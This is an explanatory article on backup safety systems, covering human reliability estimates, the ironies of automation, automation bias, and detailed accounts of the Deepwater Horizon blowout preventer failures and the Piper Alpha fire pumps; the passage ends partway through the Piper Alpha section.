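# Automatic and manually armed backup safety systems, and fallbacks for learned controllers

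## What a backup safety system is and where it depends on people

A backup safety system is a device or procedure that prevents or limits harm after the main system has failed. A reserve parachute backs up the main canopy, and a building's sprinklers back up its fire-prevention measures. Drilling rigs, nuclear reactors and aircraft have such systems. So do self-driving cars and other machines run by a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer.

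Some backups act automatically. Others act only when a person presses a button or pulls a handle, and a third kind acts automatically only if someone switched it on beforehand. Relying on people makes a backup more fragile. How much more is partly a matter of arithmetic and partly of psychology, and it also depends a good deal on what the person has to do and how long they have to do it.

### Arming and triggering

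A backup safety system must be armed and then triggered. Arming makes the backup ready to act and happens before the failure, often long before. Triggering starts the backup's action at the moment of failure. Either a person or the device can perform each step, which gives four combinations.

| | Triggered by hand | Triggered by the device |
|---|---|---|
| **Armed by hand** | A bucket of water beside a bonfire: someone fills it beforehand and someone has to throw it | A treadmill's safety cord: the runner clips it on, and a fall pulls out the key and stops the belt |
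| **Armed by the device** | An escalator's stop button: live whenever the escalator runs, useless until someone presses it | A car's airbag: ready once the ignition is on, and a crash sets it off |

A treadmill's safety cord works automatically during a fall, but only if the runner has clipped it on, and the treadmill runs just as well without it. The deadman system on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the same weakness. It could seal the well without a command from the crew, but only if someone had armed it.

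Arming is routine work that people usually have hours to do, and a colleague can check it. Triggering happens during an emergency, in whatever time the emergency allows. Nuclear risk analysts make nearly the same distinction. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review of methods for estimating human error separates errors made before an accident begins, which can leave equipment unavailable, from errors made in response to it. An NRC training course gives an example of the first kind, in which a painter leaves an emergency diesel generator inoperable after a maintenance shutdown. Such an error may have no effect for years.

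The painter's generator has a latent fault, a defect in an idle backup that shows only when the backup is tested or needed. A demand is an occasion that calls for the backup, here a grid power failure. Because demands are rare, operators look for latent faults with periodic proof tests, such as starting the generator once a month. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the backup does not do its job when a demand comes.

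A backup can also act when nothing calls for it, which is called a spurious activation. For example, a sprinkler might soak a warehouse that is not on fire. The water damage may be less serious than the effect on people, who after a few such cleanups have a reason to close the valve and so disable the sprinkler. A common-cause failure is one event or defect that disables several layers at once. A flood that reaches the main pump, for instance, will probably also reach the spare next to it.

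Some designs need no trigger in the usual sense. A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm, and a fail-safe system moves to its supposed safe state when it loses power or signal. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. A stopped train is safe almost everywhere, but not in a burning tunnel, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely.

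### The manual chain

A backup that needs a person to activate it works only if the person notices the failure, decides that the backup is needed, reaches the control and uses it in time.

The NRC course describes a case from November 1992 in which staff noticed a working radiation alarm but wrongly decided to disregard it. A clinic was treating an 82-year-old woman with a radioactive source that a machine moved into her body through catheters. The source would not go into the fifth catheter, and after several attempts the physician ended the session. At some point a radiation monitor in the treatment room began to flash. The physician and three technologists all knew of the alarm, but they thought the monitor was faulty, reset it, and sent the patient back to her nursing home without using the portable meter they had available. The source was still inside her and stayed there for almost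 four days. She died the day after it fell out, and the NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause of her death.

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a chain loses strength. Suppose that a person notices the failure with probability 0.9, decides correctly with probability 0.9, reaches the control with probability 0.95 and acts in time with probability 0.9. Then the chance that the whole chain holds is

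0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69,

and the backup fails on 31% of demands, although no single step looks bad. (Each figure has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Minutes that go on noticing are no longer there for acting.) Raising one of the 0.9s to 0.99 brings the failure rate down only to about 24%. All four steps would have to stand at 0.99 before it fell to 4%.

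Now take an automatic device, again with invented numbers, that develops latent faults at a rate λ of 0.02 a year and undergoes a proof test every T = 1 year. A fault can arise at any point between two tests, so on average it lies there for half the interval before the next test finds it. The fraction of time during which the device is secretly broken, and hence its average probability of failure on demand, is about

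λT/2 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01.

The approximation holds when λT is small, and it assumes that the test finds every fault, that repair is immediate and that the test itself causes no faults. Under these assumptions, the device fails on 1% of demands, compared with 31% for the person.

But suppose the device needs arming by hand, and people leave it unarmed 5% of the time. It works only if it is armed and has no latent fault, which has probability 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94, so it fails on about 6% of demands. Proof testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the probability of a latent fault to less than 0.1%, but the device would still fail on about 5% of demands because people leave it unarmed. Making the arming more reliable would therefore reduce failures more than improving the mechanism.

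If the person and the device fail independently, both fail on 0.31 × 0.06 of demands, or about 2%. Independence is a generous assumption, because a single event can disable both. An explosion, for example, could cut the device's cables and drive people away from the panel. If such an event accompanies one demand in twenty, the joint failure rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7%. The second layer is still worth having, since the device alone would then fail on about 11% of demands. But no improvement to either layer can bring the joint rate below 5%, because the shared event disables both on that share of demands. The NRC handbook for risk assessment lists several models for failures of this kind, including the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed fraction of each component's failures to causes that also disable its counterpart.

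People can fail from a shared cause, just as pumps can. In the clinic, all four people reached the same wrong conclusion. A course by the Idaho National Laboratory gives the formulas of SPAR-H, a simplified method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. If P is the chance that a second action fails when it is independent of the first, then its chance of failing after the first has failed is (1 + 19P)/20 under low dependence, (1 + 6P)/7 under moderate dependence and (1 + P)/2 under high dependence. If a second watcher with the same 31% failure rate joins the first and the two are independent, both fail on about 9% of demands. Under high dependence, which two colleagues looking at the same screen and talking to each other might well have, both fail on 20%.

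### How much a few more minutes help

In real systems, the chance of success depends heavily on time, unlike the fixed chance in the invented chain. Nuclear engineers have tried for decades to estimate the size of this effect.

In the SPAR-H figures that the NRC course reproduces, a crew with too little time to diagnose the fault is certain to fail. The probability of failure is 0.1 with barely adequate time (about two thirds of what the diagnosis usually takes), 0.01 with the usual time, 0.001 with extra time, and 0.0001 with time that is both more than twice the usual and more than half an hour. Once the crew has chosen a step, the starting probability of failing to carry it out is 0.001, about a tenth of that for diagnosis with the usual time. According to the course, human reliability on this scale is much lower than hardware usually achieves, and regulators who want lower failure probabilities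 are being unrealistic.

The figures derive from a curve in Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, part of a method known as THERP. The curve gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given number of minutes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) updated it for digital main control rooms (MCRs) in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*. They used Bayesian inference to adjust the handbook's probabilities, drawing on simulator runs by nine licensed crews in Korea and fourteen in experiments at the Halden laboratory's simulator. The table shows some of their raw counts beside the resulting estimates.

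| Time available | Crews that failed in the simulator | Updated median probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 of 7 on one task, 0 of 7 on another | 0.099 |
| 17 minutes | 7 of 14 | 0.035 |
| 20 minutes | 1 of 14 | 0.023 |
| 32 minutes | 0 of 10 on one task, 7 of 10 on another | 0.0007 |
| 50 minutes | 0 of 21 over three tasks | 0.00017 |
| 100 minutes | 0 of 7 on one task, 9 of 9 on another | 0.00007 |

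The estimated failure probability falls steadily as crews have more time, but the observed failure counts do not. On one task all nine crews failed with 100 minutes available, while the updated curve gives a failure probability below one in ten thousand for that length of time. Part of the gap is legitimate, because the curve describes nominal conditions and analysts are supposed to multiply it by factors for stress, training, teamwork and so on. But the factors that Kim and colleagues derived lie between about 1.3 and 8.9 each, and the two largest together would raise the estimate only to about one in 400. The type of task seems to have mattered at least as much as the time available. The estimate also drops twentyfold between 25 and 32 minutes, probably more because of the curve they started from than because of how crews perform. Their uncertainty range at 32 minutes runs from roughly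 0.00003 to 0.013.

The original time curve is not very well founded, because it rests on expert judgement. According to the NRC review, a few of the error probabilities in THERP have some basis in observation, and the rest are the judgement of the people who wrote it. In another document, the NRC acknowledges that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions.

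The evidence is better for the general shape than for the numbers. In the 1980s the US electricity industry's research institute observed 117 kinds of operator response in simulators at six plants and collected more than a thousand data points. According to the Idaho National Laboratory course, the results supported a strong effect of time when time was short, but not the other factors the researchers had proposed. The method developed from the experiment is too optimistic when time is not the constraint. *Evaluation of New Developments in Cognitive Error Modeling and Quantification* (1996) found that this method and a French counterpart only partly improved on the older curves.

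The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) describes a newer NRC method that adds the chance that the crew has too little time to the chance that it reasons wrongly despite having enough. PNNL also warns against using a single figure for the time a task needs, since crews and conditions vary and an average can hide the slow cases. Separating the two chances fits the simulator counts better than a single curve does. More time helps a crew that is on the right track but may do little for one that has settled on the wrong explanation.

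So the evidence supports the claim that operators fail less often when they have more time, at least over the first minutes of an emergency. A failure probability such as 0.0001 after an hour is much less trustworthy. That uncertainty hardly matters for a backup that leaves its operator a few seconds, because all these methods give a failure probability near 1 when the time is too short to understand what is happening.

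### Bainbridge's argument

All these estimates concern trained crews whose job is to run the plant, but many backups rely on someone who has spent the day watching a machine do the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why that person is badly placed to take over. Designers who think the operator unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and with the duty to step in when the automation fails.

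Each step of the manual chain suffers, and noticing suffers most. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore has to be left to an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge remarked that making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault, because a control loop that compensates for the fault keeps the readings normal until it can compensate no further, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

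Deciding what to do depends on knowing what the process has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm has no time for this and must decide on minimal information. Acting depends on skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a setting in a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a year or two of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also have to step in when something is already wrong, which takes more than ordinary skill.

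Bainbridge also thought that the common task of checking a computer's decisions as they happen is impossible in principle when engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can. The person can at most judge roughly whether the decisions look acceptable.

She recommended that operators practise at the controls every shift, or on a simulator if that was not possible, and that alarms and displays be improved. She did not expect this to solve the problem completely, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Automation that rarely fails also gives its operators little practice, so the most reliable systems may need the largest training budgets. She mentioned a plant where operators got practice by switching the process to manual on the night shift when no manager was there.

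The argument draws on experiments at some points (vigilance, the smoothness of skilled control) and on reasoning at others, and it does not quantify the harm. Later work has mostly supported her. Strauch revisited the paper in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), after a career at the US National Transportation Safety Board. He cites a very direct test of her claim, an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation doing so. He also concludes that the problems she described remain unsolved despite all the research and accident investigations, and that a lack of manual practice contributed to at least one aviation accident. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examined case studies from three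 fields to see where the ironies persisted. Strauch found little in the original paper to retract. By his count, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by late 2016, though that measures its influence rather than its correctness.

Part of this problem is called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently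 played a part. Such case studies don't measure how common the bias is among drivers of these cars, but they show that a warning does not guarantee attention. This matters for any design that relies on a driver to take over within seconds, as Uber's test car in Tempe did. The paper also describes harm from the opposite bias in a naval weapons system whose users trusted the automation too little, as the clinic's staff did with their flashing monitor.

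### The case for people as backups

The usual, and sound, reason for keeping people in this role despite their weaknesses is that an automatic backup covers only the failures its designers thought of. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of operating trouble. A protective device based on a mistaken understanding of the plant will act on that mistake, but a person can notice it. Written procedures also cover only what their writers anticipated, and operators routinely fill the gaps.

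Engineers tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability and try to contain it with training, procedures, design and automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of these measures would work at all if people did not keep adapting them to circumstances. If that is right, accident records give a skewed picture, because they list the occasions when a person failed but seldom those when a person corrected a problem. A count of such corrections would make the argument stronger.

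People may be the only backup for an unforeseen failure and still be a poor one. ATHEANA, one of the NRC's more elaborate methods, starts from the premise that highly trained staff seldom make serious errors at random. According to the NRC course, they make such errors when a situation is unfamiliar and their training and procedures do not fit it, or when some other unusual set of circumstances arises. Those are the same situations that a human backup is meant to handle.

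Whether a backup can depend on a person is largely a matter of how quickly the failure develops, and Bainbridge's rule for this is still useful. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, responses that operators have practised until they are automatic can gain time. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. She thought the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

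## Deepwater Horizon: the manual button and the armed deadman system

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had an emergency button for its crew and an automatic system meant to work when nobody could use the button. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well, which the contractor Transocean was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, came up onto the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. Someone on the bridge pressed the button, apparently without effect. The automatic system probably activated, but the well kept flowing. Much of the evidence about both systems comes from *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), part of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation.

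The crew had almost finished closing the well temporarily so that a production facility could return to it later. They had misread a test of the cement at the bottom and believed it sealed the well, so they were replacing the drilling mud, whose weight held the oil and gas down, with seawater. That left only one physical barrier between the reservoir and the rig, a device on the seafloor called a blowout preventer, and it was open. BP and Transocean both had internal standards that called for two barriers, but they counted an open preventer as one because they assumed the crew or the emergency systems would close it in time.

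### Four routes to one ram

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well. Drill pipe runs down from the rig inside a wider pipe, the riser, then through the preventer and into the well. The Deepwater Horizon's preventer had two annular preventers, which are rubber rings that squeeze inward around whatever passes through them, and three pipe rams, which close around the drill pipe from the sides. The lowest pipe ram was installed upside down to make pressure tests quicker, so it was of no use against a blowout. Two rams above the pipe rams could cut pipe. The casing shear ram could cut thick pipe but could not seal the well. The blind shear ram's blades could cut the drill pipe and then seal the well.

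The crew worked the preventer from panels in the driller's cabin and on the bridge. Pressing a button sent a signal down armoured cables to two control pods on the preventer, the blue pod and the yellow pod. Each pod contained two computers and its own solenoid valves. In a solenoid valve, current through a wire coil pulls up an iron plunger and lets through the hydraulic fluid that moves the ram. Without current, a spring holds the plunger down and the valve stays shut, so losing power did not by itself close the rams. Unlike a train's air brakes, this preventer needed live electronics, charged batteries and bottles of pressurised fluid on the seafloor to act.

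In an emergency there were four ways to close the blind shear ram:

- The emergency disconnect was a button on the rig. It closed the ram and then released the riser, so that the rig could move away from the well.
- The deadman system closed the ram automatically if the preventer lost its connections to the rig. It did not release the riser.
- The autoshear closed the ram automatically if the upper section of the preventer came away from the lower one.
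- An underwater robot could go down and operate some of the preventer's functions directly, including the ram.

The four routes gave a lot of protection against a failure of the controls. But they all relied on the same ram, so anything that stopped it from cutting and sealing would defeat all four.

Someone had to arm the deadman by hand from one of the two control panels on the rig. After that, the computers in both pods checked for three conditions:

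1. loss of electrical power and communication from the rig;
2. loss of communication between the two pods;
3. loss of hydraulic pressure from the rig.

The deadman acted only if all three conditions held. This requirement was presumably meant to prevent spurious activation, such as a faulty cable causing the system to cut the drill pipe. But none of the conditions involved oil or gas in the well, so the deadman could not detect a blowout directly. It could act only after something had wrecked the connection to the rig, and during a blowout the likely cause was an explosion.

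The design let the crew leave the deadman switched off, but they had probably armed it. When investigators first examined the blue pod, their computer showed the deadman still active on one of the pod's two computers. Transocean said that a photograph from 10 April showed it active on the yellow pod too, although the U.S. Chemical Safety Board could not confirm this. The *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), which the contractor Engineering Services wrote for the board, also treats the system as armed.

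### The evening of 20 April

The times below come from pressure data that the rig transmitted to shore, from witnesses and from the board's computer simulation of the well.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 8:51 | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 9:08 to 9:09 | The crew stops the pumps to check the returning fluid for oil; about nine barrels a minute are now entering the well |
| 9:31 | The driller looks into an odd difference in pressure |
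| about 9:43 | The crew closes the upper annular preventer, which does not seal |
| about 9:47 | The crew probably closes the middle pipe ram, and perhaps the upper one; the flow from the well stops |
| about 9:49 | The first explosions occur and the data transmission ends |
| 9:52 to 9:56 | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button on the bridge; there is no sign that it works |

About 52 minutes passed between oil and gas first entering the well and the crew first trying to close the preventer. Most of that time went on the first steps of the manual response, noticing the problem and recognising what it was. According to the simulation, the signs were already strong at 9:09, when the crew was checking the returning fluid for another purpose. They declared the fluid free of mud and sent it overboard.

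Once the crew understood the situation, they acted fairly quickly. The annular preventer leaked, probably because the flow had worn away its rubber as it closed, but the crew sealed the well with a pipe ram four minutes later, about two minutes before the first explosions. By the time the ram closed, a large amount of gas was already in the riser above the preventer, where no robust barrier remained. The crew had routed the riser's flow to a tank that separates gas from mud, and the volume overwhelmed the tank within moments.

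### What the explosion disconnected

The emergency disconnect needed a working cable between the rig and the seafloor. Engineering Services agrees with BP and other investigators that the explosions and fire had already cut communication with the preventer when the crew member pressed the button, three to seven minutes after the first blast. This is the common-cause failure from the earlier arithmetic, and it makes a manual trigger least reliable in the kind of emergency it is meant for.

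If the crew had pressed the button earlier, the cables would at least have been intact. But doing so would also have cut the pipe and disconnected the rig from the well while the crew still hoped to control the well by ordinary means, and few people would make that decision quickly.

The same damage should have triggered the deadman, because losing the power cables, communication cables and hydraulic line would have met all three of its conditions. The designers had made the loss of manual control the signal for the automatic system to take over, which is a good way to pair the two. The pods would then have switched to their own batteries and the stored hydraulic fluid, and any one of the four computers should have been able to complete the sequence.

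### Redundancy with hidden faults

Both pods were faulty before the accident, and nobody on the rig seems to have known.

In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. No one has established when or how this happened. The board believes that arming the deadman disabled the pod, because the bad wiring then gave it a false indication that power and communication from the rig had failed. On this account, the pod kept checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure until it had drained the 27-volt battery it needed for an emergency.

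The batteries were also old. Cameron, which made both the batteries and the preventer, recommended replacing the batteries after a year of operation, 33 activations or five years on the shelf. The crew had apparently last replaced them in November 2007, although testimony conflicts about which pod was in which position. Engineering Services did not think age was the cause, because the blue pod's 9-volt batteries had run continuously and still passed their tests, while the 27-volt battery should hardly have been used.

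The yellow pod's fault was in the solenoid valve that sent high-pressure fluid to the blind shear ram. For redundancy, the valve had two coils, each controlled by a different computer and strong enough to open the valve alone. But someone had wired one coil backwards, so when both were on, their magnetic fields cancelled and the valve stayed shut. The valve still opened when only one coil was on, because a coil attracts the iron plunger whichever way the current flows. In laboratory tests, the recovered valve opened every time only one coil had current, and stayed shut all but once when both did.

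A valve with one coil could not have failed in this way. The second coil was meant as a backup for the first, but the wiring error made it counteract the first.

The yellow pod probably worked on the night because of another fault. Its two computers had separate 9-volt batteries, and one battery was failing. The computer it powered could not send its command, so that computer's coil stayed off and the other coil opened the valve unopposed. Engineering Services calls the battery failure "serendipitous", and with a healthy battery the deadman would most likely have done nothing.

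Any one of the four computers should have been enough. The two in the blue pod had no usable power for their valves, and one of the two in the yellow pod was dead. Its failure allowed the yellow pod's other computer to succeed.

Some invented numbers show how much protection can be lost in this way without anyone noticing. Suppose each of the four computers and each of the two 27-volt batteries has a one in ten chance of having failed, the failures are independent, and the wiring is correct. A pod works if its battery and at least one of its two computers work, which has probability 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. Both pods are then out of action about 1.2% of the time. If the blue pod and one of the yellow pod's computers have already failed, the system depends on one computer and one battery, and the chance that at least one of them has failed is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The probability of failure is now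 about sixteen times as high, but a test that triggers the deadman and checks whether the ram closes would still succeed about four times out of five.

According to Engineering Services, the control system on Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer gave the crew no way to test the four subsystems separately, either on deck or on the seafloor. Three of them could have failed and the overall test would still have passed. A fault in the yellow pod might even have caused a test to pass.

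A second solenoid valve in the yellow pod had its coils miswired in the same way. This valve was in ordinary use, helping to set the closing pressure of the upper annular preventer, but the board found no complaint about that pressure in the daily drilling reports. When technicians tested the pod after the accident, a Cameron representative noted that the valve was slow to fire. Bench tests on a similar valve suggested that pressing the button repeatedly, instead of holding it down, might have opened it. There is no direct evidence that the crew did this, but if they did, their workaround kept the rig working while the wiring fault went unrecorded.

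### Why the ram did not seal the well

The deadman's last step was to push the blades of the blind shear ram through the drill pipe. The ram could cut a pipe that ran down the middle of the preventer, but investigators who recovered the preventer found that the pipe had been off to one side, partly outside the blades. The ram had cut some of the pipe and squeezed the rest between parts that had no cutting edge, so it could not close fully. Later modelling showed that it could not have cut a pipe in that position.

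The board's explanation for the pipe's position begins with the crew's success at 9:47. The closed pipe ram sealed the space around the drill pipe, but the pipe itself still ran through the ram and held the full pressure of the well. Above the ram, the pressure outside the pipe was much lower, and it went on falling as fluid left the riser. No real pipe is perfectly straight. Where a pipe curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the bend is a little longer than the wall on the inside, so internal pressure has a larger area to push on and the net force bends the pipe further. If the difference in pressure is large enough, the pipe buckles. Engineers call the combined effect of this pressure difference and the forces along the pipe effective compression. They already knew of it in pipelines and risers, but the main reports on the accident had not used it to explain the buckling. (A contractor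 working for Transocean had proposed it, and Transocean left it out of its own report.)

On this account, the manual and automatic layers interfered with each other. When the crew closed the pipe ram, it stopped the flow but also bent the pipe out of reach of the shear ram's blades. The shear ram then punctured the pipe, which was still holding back the well's pressure, and the flow started again within minutes of the crew stopping it. The backup therefore probably reopened a well that the crew had briefly shut in, though it is hard to say how long the pipe would have held on a burning rig if the shear ram had stayed open.

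In the board's modelling, the force of the flowing fluid alone did not buckle the pipe. The explosion might instead have broken the support at the top of the pipe, so that the weight of pipe and equipment pushed down from above. The board considered this unlikely but could not rule it out. For the pipe to buckle this way, the closed pipe rams would have had to grip it well enough to carry about 178,000 pounds. Anecdotal industry experience suggests a grip of 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The board asked BP and Cameron for data that might have settled the question but did not get it.

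During all the rig's drilling at Macondo before 20 April, the crew used 6⅝-inch drill pipe, which exceeded the manufacturer's published cutting capability for the ram. In those weeks, there were four emergency ways of triggering the ram, but it could not be relied on to cut the pipe, even if the pipe was centred.

### How sure it is that the deadman acted

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the deadman most likely triggered just after the first explosions and partly closed the ram, and acknowledged that this contradicts earlier published theories. BP, Transocean, the federal offshore regulator at the time, the National Academy of Engineering and a presidential commission had all considered whether the deadman worked, but most published before the tests on the preventer were complete. The other clear opportunity for the ram to close came on 22 April, about 33 hours after the explosions,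 when responders used an underwater robot to trigger the autoshear. Video supports that activation but does not show whether the ram had already moved two days earlier.

Transocean, the only other party to report after all the testing, agreed that the deadman had worked on 20 April but thought that the blue pod had carried out the sequence. On that theory, the blue pod's battery ran down afterwards, so its flat state does not show what condition it was in beforehand. The board rejected this theory because the wiring faults would have drained the battery earlier.

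Some of the disagreement comes from a mistake about a switch on the test equipment, which powered either one coil of a valve or both. Later checks found that Det Norske Veritas, the company that examined the recovered preventer, had mixed up the two settings. Reports that relied on the first round of tests had therefore stated that the miswired valve opened with both coils on, when only one had been on.

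The board's account is weakest on the failing 9-volt battery. The yellow pod could have worked on the night of 20 April only if that battery was too weak to run its computer. But when technicians tried the pod's deadman sequence at the surface about two weeks later, the miswired valve would not open, as expected if both coils were getting current. In later tests on shore, the ram closed in all three runs, the first time after a delay, and the board infers that the battery died during that first run. The account therefore requires a battery that was too weak in April to have run the computer in May and for part of a test many months later.

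The board's explanation is that batteries deliver less power in the cold. The water at the wellhead was near 2°C, while the tests on shore were at about 21°C. Heat from the electronics kept the battery's housing warmer than its surroundings in both places, and testimony put the housing at perhaps 16°C on the seafloor. The board calculated that this was still cold enough to matter. A weak battery can also recover some voltage when nothing is drawing on it. The explanation is plausible and fits the delayed first test well, but it relies heavily on the behavior of one marginal battery. The board also could not rule out that the valve opened intermittently with both coils working. It seems fair to say that the deadman probably acted. The finding that both pods had latent faults does not depend on whether it did.

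### What the tests had missed

In 2010 neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required anyone to test the deadman. Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested it before the preventer was lowered to the Macondo well or while the preventer was there. The crew also could not read the charge of the pods' batteries from the rig.

The crew regularly tested the blind shear ram by closing and reopening it while the preventer was in service. But the ram had two hydraulic circuits with separate solenoid valves. One worked at 1,500 pounds per square inch and was for ordinary use with no pipe in the way. The other worked at 4,000 and was for cutting pipe in an emergency. The regular tests used only the low-pressure circuit, and the miswired valve was in the high-pressure one, so the crew could see the ram close and reasonably conclude that it worked. The emergency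 disconnect also depended on the high-pressure circuit, so the fault threatened both the manual and automatic routes.

Daily tests of the low-pressure circuit would not have detected the miswired valve. According to the board, neither pod could have passed the manufacturer's factory test in the condition investigators found it, so a suitable test existed, but nobody had to repeat it once the equipment was in use.

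### US rules since the accident

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which now regulates US offshore drilling, describes the first changes in its 2019 rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*. A drilling safety rule came in October 2010, and a much larger rule in April 2016 put the requirements for controlling wells in one place. The bureau revised the 2016 rule in 2019 and 2023. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the equipment requirements are now in *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?* (30 CFR 250.734; BOP stands for blowout preventer), and the testing requirements are in *What are the BOP system testing requirements?* (30 CFR 250.737). Many of these requirements address a particular weakness of the Deepwater Horizon.

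| Deepwater Horizon in 2010 | Current US rule |
|---|---|
| No duty to test the deadman | Operators must test it at the surface before installation and again on the seafloor, and verify that the shear rams close |
| No way to read the pods' battery charge from the rig | Rigs whose pods have such batteries must let personnel monitor the charge |
| One blind shear ram for every emergency route | The preventer must have two shear rams, and the deadman, the autoshear and the emergency disconnect must each close both in sequence |
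| Drill pipe outside the blades | The preventer must be able to move the whole pipe into the cutting area |

The seafloor test comes close to the conditions of a real emergency. The operator must secure the well, keep an underwater robot on the bottom, trigger the deadman and hold 1,000 pounds per square inch against the closed blind shear ram for five minutes. The operator must also record the pressure left in the fluid bottles and submit test procedures that include diagrams of the circuits used in a real emergency. This last requirement addresses the old practice of testing the ram through the wrong circuit. The operator must repeat the deadman test when reconnecting the preventer after repairs.

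Section 250.737 sets no regular interval for further deadman tests while the preventer stays on the well. The shear rams, by contrast, need a function test every 14 days, or every 21 with approval. A fault that develops in the deadman after the first seafloor test could therefore go undetected for the rest of the job, unless the battery reading reveals it or the regulator's district manager asks for more tests.

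Two shear rams give two chances to cut the pipe, and the rule requires a delay between them to get the best possible seal. But only one ram has to be able to seal the well, so a preventer can comply and still depend on a single ram for sealing.

Section 250.734 requires a deadman, an autoshear and an emergency disconnect on rigs that hold their position with thrusters, as the Deepwater Horizon did. Moored rigs need only the first two, which are automatic. The rule defines the emergency disconnect as a manual system, so the button remains as one of several layers of protection. Control panels must also require two-handed operation for all critical functions, for example with a second button that the operator holds down at the same time. This protects against accidental activation but makes the functions slightly harder to trigger in an emergency. That is probably a good tradeoff for a button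 that cuts the pipe and disconnects the rig from the well, especially now that operators must test the automatic systems that back it up.

BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), the latest amendment, was published on 10 June and took effect on 10 August. It replaced the 2012 edition of API Standard 53, an industry standard for well control equipment, with the 2018 edition. Operators must follow the standard because the regulations incorporate it. The 2018 edition now governs how quickly an underwater robot must be able to operate the preventer (section 250.734) and supplies the general testing requirements (section 250.737), although section 250.737 prevails where the two conflict. The bureau listed changes to control systems and testing among the differences between the editions, and expected no extra cost because the industry was already using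 the newer one. The requirements for two shear rams, the seafloor deadman test, battery monitoring and two-handed controls predate the amendment.

A separate proposal that BSEE published in February 2026 would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed component. Operators would also no longer have to send failure reports to the bureau when a designated third party already collects them.

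Hidden faults in redundant parts are harder to regulate. In 2014 the board warned that the deadman tests introduced after the accident could still miss defects like those in the Deepwater Horizon's pods. The current rules are stricter than those the board was assessing, and they require an operable redundant pod system. But section 250.737 requires proof that the deadman closes the rams and does not itself require proof that each pod, and each computer within a pod, could close them alone. Neither section specifies when the crew must arm the deadman or how to check that they have.

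## Piper Alpha and Buncefield: automatic protection out of service

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had probably armed its deadman system, but the system had hidden faults. In two earlier British disasters, an automatic system could not act because of how people had left it. On the oil platform Piper Alpha, the crew had deliberately switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers. At the Buncefield fuel depot, maintenance staff had tested a switch meant to stop a tank from overflowing and unknowingly left the switch disabled.

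### Fire pumps on manual

Piper Alpha was an Occidental Petroleum oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump handling condensate (a flammable liquid, mostly propane, that the platform separated from its gas) stopped working, and the operators apparently started the spare. They did not know that maintenance workers had removed a relief valve from the spare pump's pipework and put a loosely fitted cover in its place. Condensate leaked out and exploded at about 10 p.m. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

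The platform had diesel pumps that fed seawater to the spray heads of a deluge system. A fire would start the pumps in automatic mode, but in manual mode somebody had to go to them to start them. Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that for many years the crew had switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. The inlets had grilles to keep divers out of the pipes, but a pump that started without warning could still drag in anyone within about five metres and seriously injure them. A few years earlier, a diver had been sucked into a pipe and survived.

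Accounts differ on how much of the time the automatic start was off. Macleod and Richardson say it was off most of the time because diving was such a regular part of the work. FABIG, an engineering group focused on fires and explosions, says it was off up to half the time in the summer months, which is still very high for a backup.

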